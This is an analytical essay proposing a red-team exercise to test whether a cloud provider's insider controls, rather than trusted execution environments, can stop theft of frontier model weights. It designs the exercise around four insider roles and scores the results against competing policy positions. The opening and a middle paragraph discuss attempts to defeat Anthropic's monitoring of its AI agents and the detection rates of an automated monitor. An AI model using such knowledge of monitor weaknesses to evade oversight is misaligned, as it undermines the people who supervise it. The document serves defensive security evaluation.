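A much better way to find out whether the controls work is to have a red team, a group of skilled attackers, try to beat them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already expected periodic testing of this kind by independent experts as part of ASL-3 security. ai.rud.is reports an outside test of a related control, in which one METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched, even though the company had already thought hard about its monitoring.

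A decisive test of the cloud provider would be larger. The provider would set aside racks with the same accelerators, software, locks and guards as its production racks. These racks would hold a file of random numbers as large as a frontier model instead of a real model, so a successful theft would harm nobody. The team would succeed if it gave the observers a readable copy that matched the file's fingerprint.

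The team would take each of the four insider roles in turn:

- As a technician, a team member gets a badge, a toolkit and genuine repair orders, but no system password.
- As an administrator, the member gets a privileged account and works remotely.
- As a platform engineer, the member submits a disguised flaw in the hypervisor through the normal code review. The organisers stop any change that passes before it reaches real customers.
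- For the executive's role, a real senior manager gives the orders, and the staff who receive them believe that they are genuine.

Another round should pair a technician with an administrator, because the TEE.fail attack needed both kinds of access. The executive's team should also be allowed to take a spare server to a workshop, because a test confined to the guarded hall would omit the easiest version of Habryka's scenario.

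Testers in each role would attack two sets of racks, one with trusted execution environments (TEEs) switched on and one without. The racks without TEEs should have every compensating control the provider proposes, while the racks with TEEs need only the provider's ordinary controls. If both sets had the same controls, the test would measure what a TEE adds rather than whether other controls can replace it. A developer that keeps its key in the provider's key management service should test that arrangement too, because staff who can use the key don't need to break the TEE.

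Observers would record whether the team got the file, how long extraction took, and how long the provider took to detect the theft and act. The most important result is whether the provider acted before extraction finished. An alarm after 20 days would be early enough to stop a network copy that takes 116 days, but too late if a technician left with a full drive on the first evening. A 116-day test would be impractical, so the team could copy part of the file over the network and the observers could scale up the time. This would be somewhat unfair to the provider, because a smaller transfer is less likely to set off an alarm.

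The EU code describes a typical non-state attacker as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It assumes that these attackers start without access to the target. A red team with the same resources and an insider's access would be a fair model of a corporate espionage team at the provider.

The number of attempts also limits what the test can show. If five attempts in the same role all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Thirty failures lower that limit to about 10%. Making thirty attempts for each of four roles on two kinds of rack would take 240 attempts, far more than this budget would cover. The test is therefore better at revealing weaknesses, which takes only one success, than at proving there are none. Repeated failures show only that this team didn't find a working route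 with the time and money it had.

Anthropic's published results for an automated monitor of its coding tool illustrate the problem. The monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks and all five attacks in a more realistic set. Those five are probably closer to a real attack, but catching five out of five is consistent with a true detection rate of only 55%.

The observers have to be independent of both companies. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Anthropic wants to reassure its customers, so none of them would gain from a bad result. The EU code's definition of an independent external party would work. It requires that the party not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and that the company not control the party's conclusions. The observers should choose the racks and the dates, because otherwise the provider could assign its best guards for the month.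 They could publish the scores for each role and withhold the methods until the provider has fixed the weaknesses.

The people running the controls should not know that a test is under way, so an executive's order to steal from a customer would look real to them, and some would obey it. The provider would have to promise in advance not to punish them, and the observers would need the authority to stop the exercise before an employee called the police. In a real theft, an executive could also apply pressure that a test cannot copy, such as months of favours or the threat of dismissal, so the test would probably overstate how often employees refuse.

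### What the Defense Department's tests offer

The US Defense Department has chosen to test zero trust by attacking it. Its 2022 strategy lists 91 activities that its components must complete by the end of fiscal year 2027 to reach a "target" level of zero trust, and another 61 for an advanced level. The department's zero-trust office planned for government hackers, including the NSA's red team, to attack systems that commercial cloud companies proposed, so that components couldn't claim to have finished an activity simply by ticking it off. The Navy's Flank Speed, a cloud service for office work that runs on Microsoft's software, went through such assessments. By late 2024 it had completed all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

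These tests concern zero-trust architecture, not a zero-trust relationship, so a high score for Flank Speed does not show whether a Microsoft executive could have one of its servers opened.

The precedent is useful for its method. The Pentagon made hostile testing a condition of sale instead of accepting suppliers' descriptions of their controls as proof, and large cloud companies agreed. An AI developer has less power over its suppliers than the Pentagon does, but it is still a very large customer. Suppliers would find it harder to refuse several developers asking together, or a government asking on their behalf.

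### Which results would favour which position

The red team's scores would be evidence for or against the positions of Kasten, Habryka and Karnofsky.

| Result | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| With or without TEEs, every role fails or someone stops the theft before the copy is complete | Kasten's: layered controls give comparable protection |
| Lone employees fail everywhere, and the executive's team succeeds only where there are no TEEs | Habryka's: controls under the provider's own management cannot replace the hardware |
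| The executive's team needs many helpers, and some of them refuse or report it | Karnofsky's, in part: an attempt would be risky enough to deter a company |

The executive's team might also succeed against both kinds of rack. The laboratory attacks of 2025 make this quite plausible for the processors they broke. That result would count against Kasten, but it would not support buying the same TEEs as a remedy. It would favour either the TEE that RAND specified for SL4, which has its own protection against physical attack, or a guarded hall where the developer's inspectors decide who may open a rack.

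A test could show that the controls work against one role and fail against another. If the technician fails on every rack and the platform engineer succeeds on every rack, the provider has a good substitute for hardware isolation against the technician, but also a serious problem with code review that neither kind of rack solves. An average across the roles would hide both facts. The usual tests for a compensating control also require a separate answer for each role.

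Karnofsky's position depends least on the red team's scores, because they don't measure a company's willingness to steal or the harm it would do with a copy. His case would still weaken if the red team could steal the weights easily and without being detected, because fear of discovery is one reason for a provider not to steal them. Evidence about harm would have to come from other sources, mainly assessments of how much a stolen model would speed up a rival's research.

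A provider could also decline to take part. It might have legitimate reasons, such as the risk to other customers on the site or a reluctance to deceive its own guards. A refusal wouldn't show that its controls fail, but the developer would then be relying on documents that don't measure protection to call them equivalent. The developer could fairly ask for something in return, such as its own locks on the racks.
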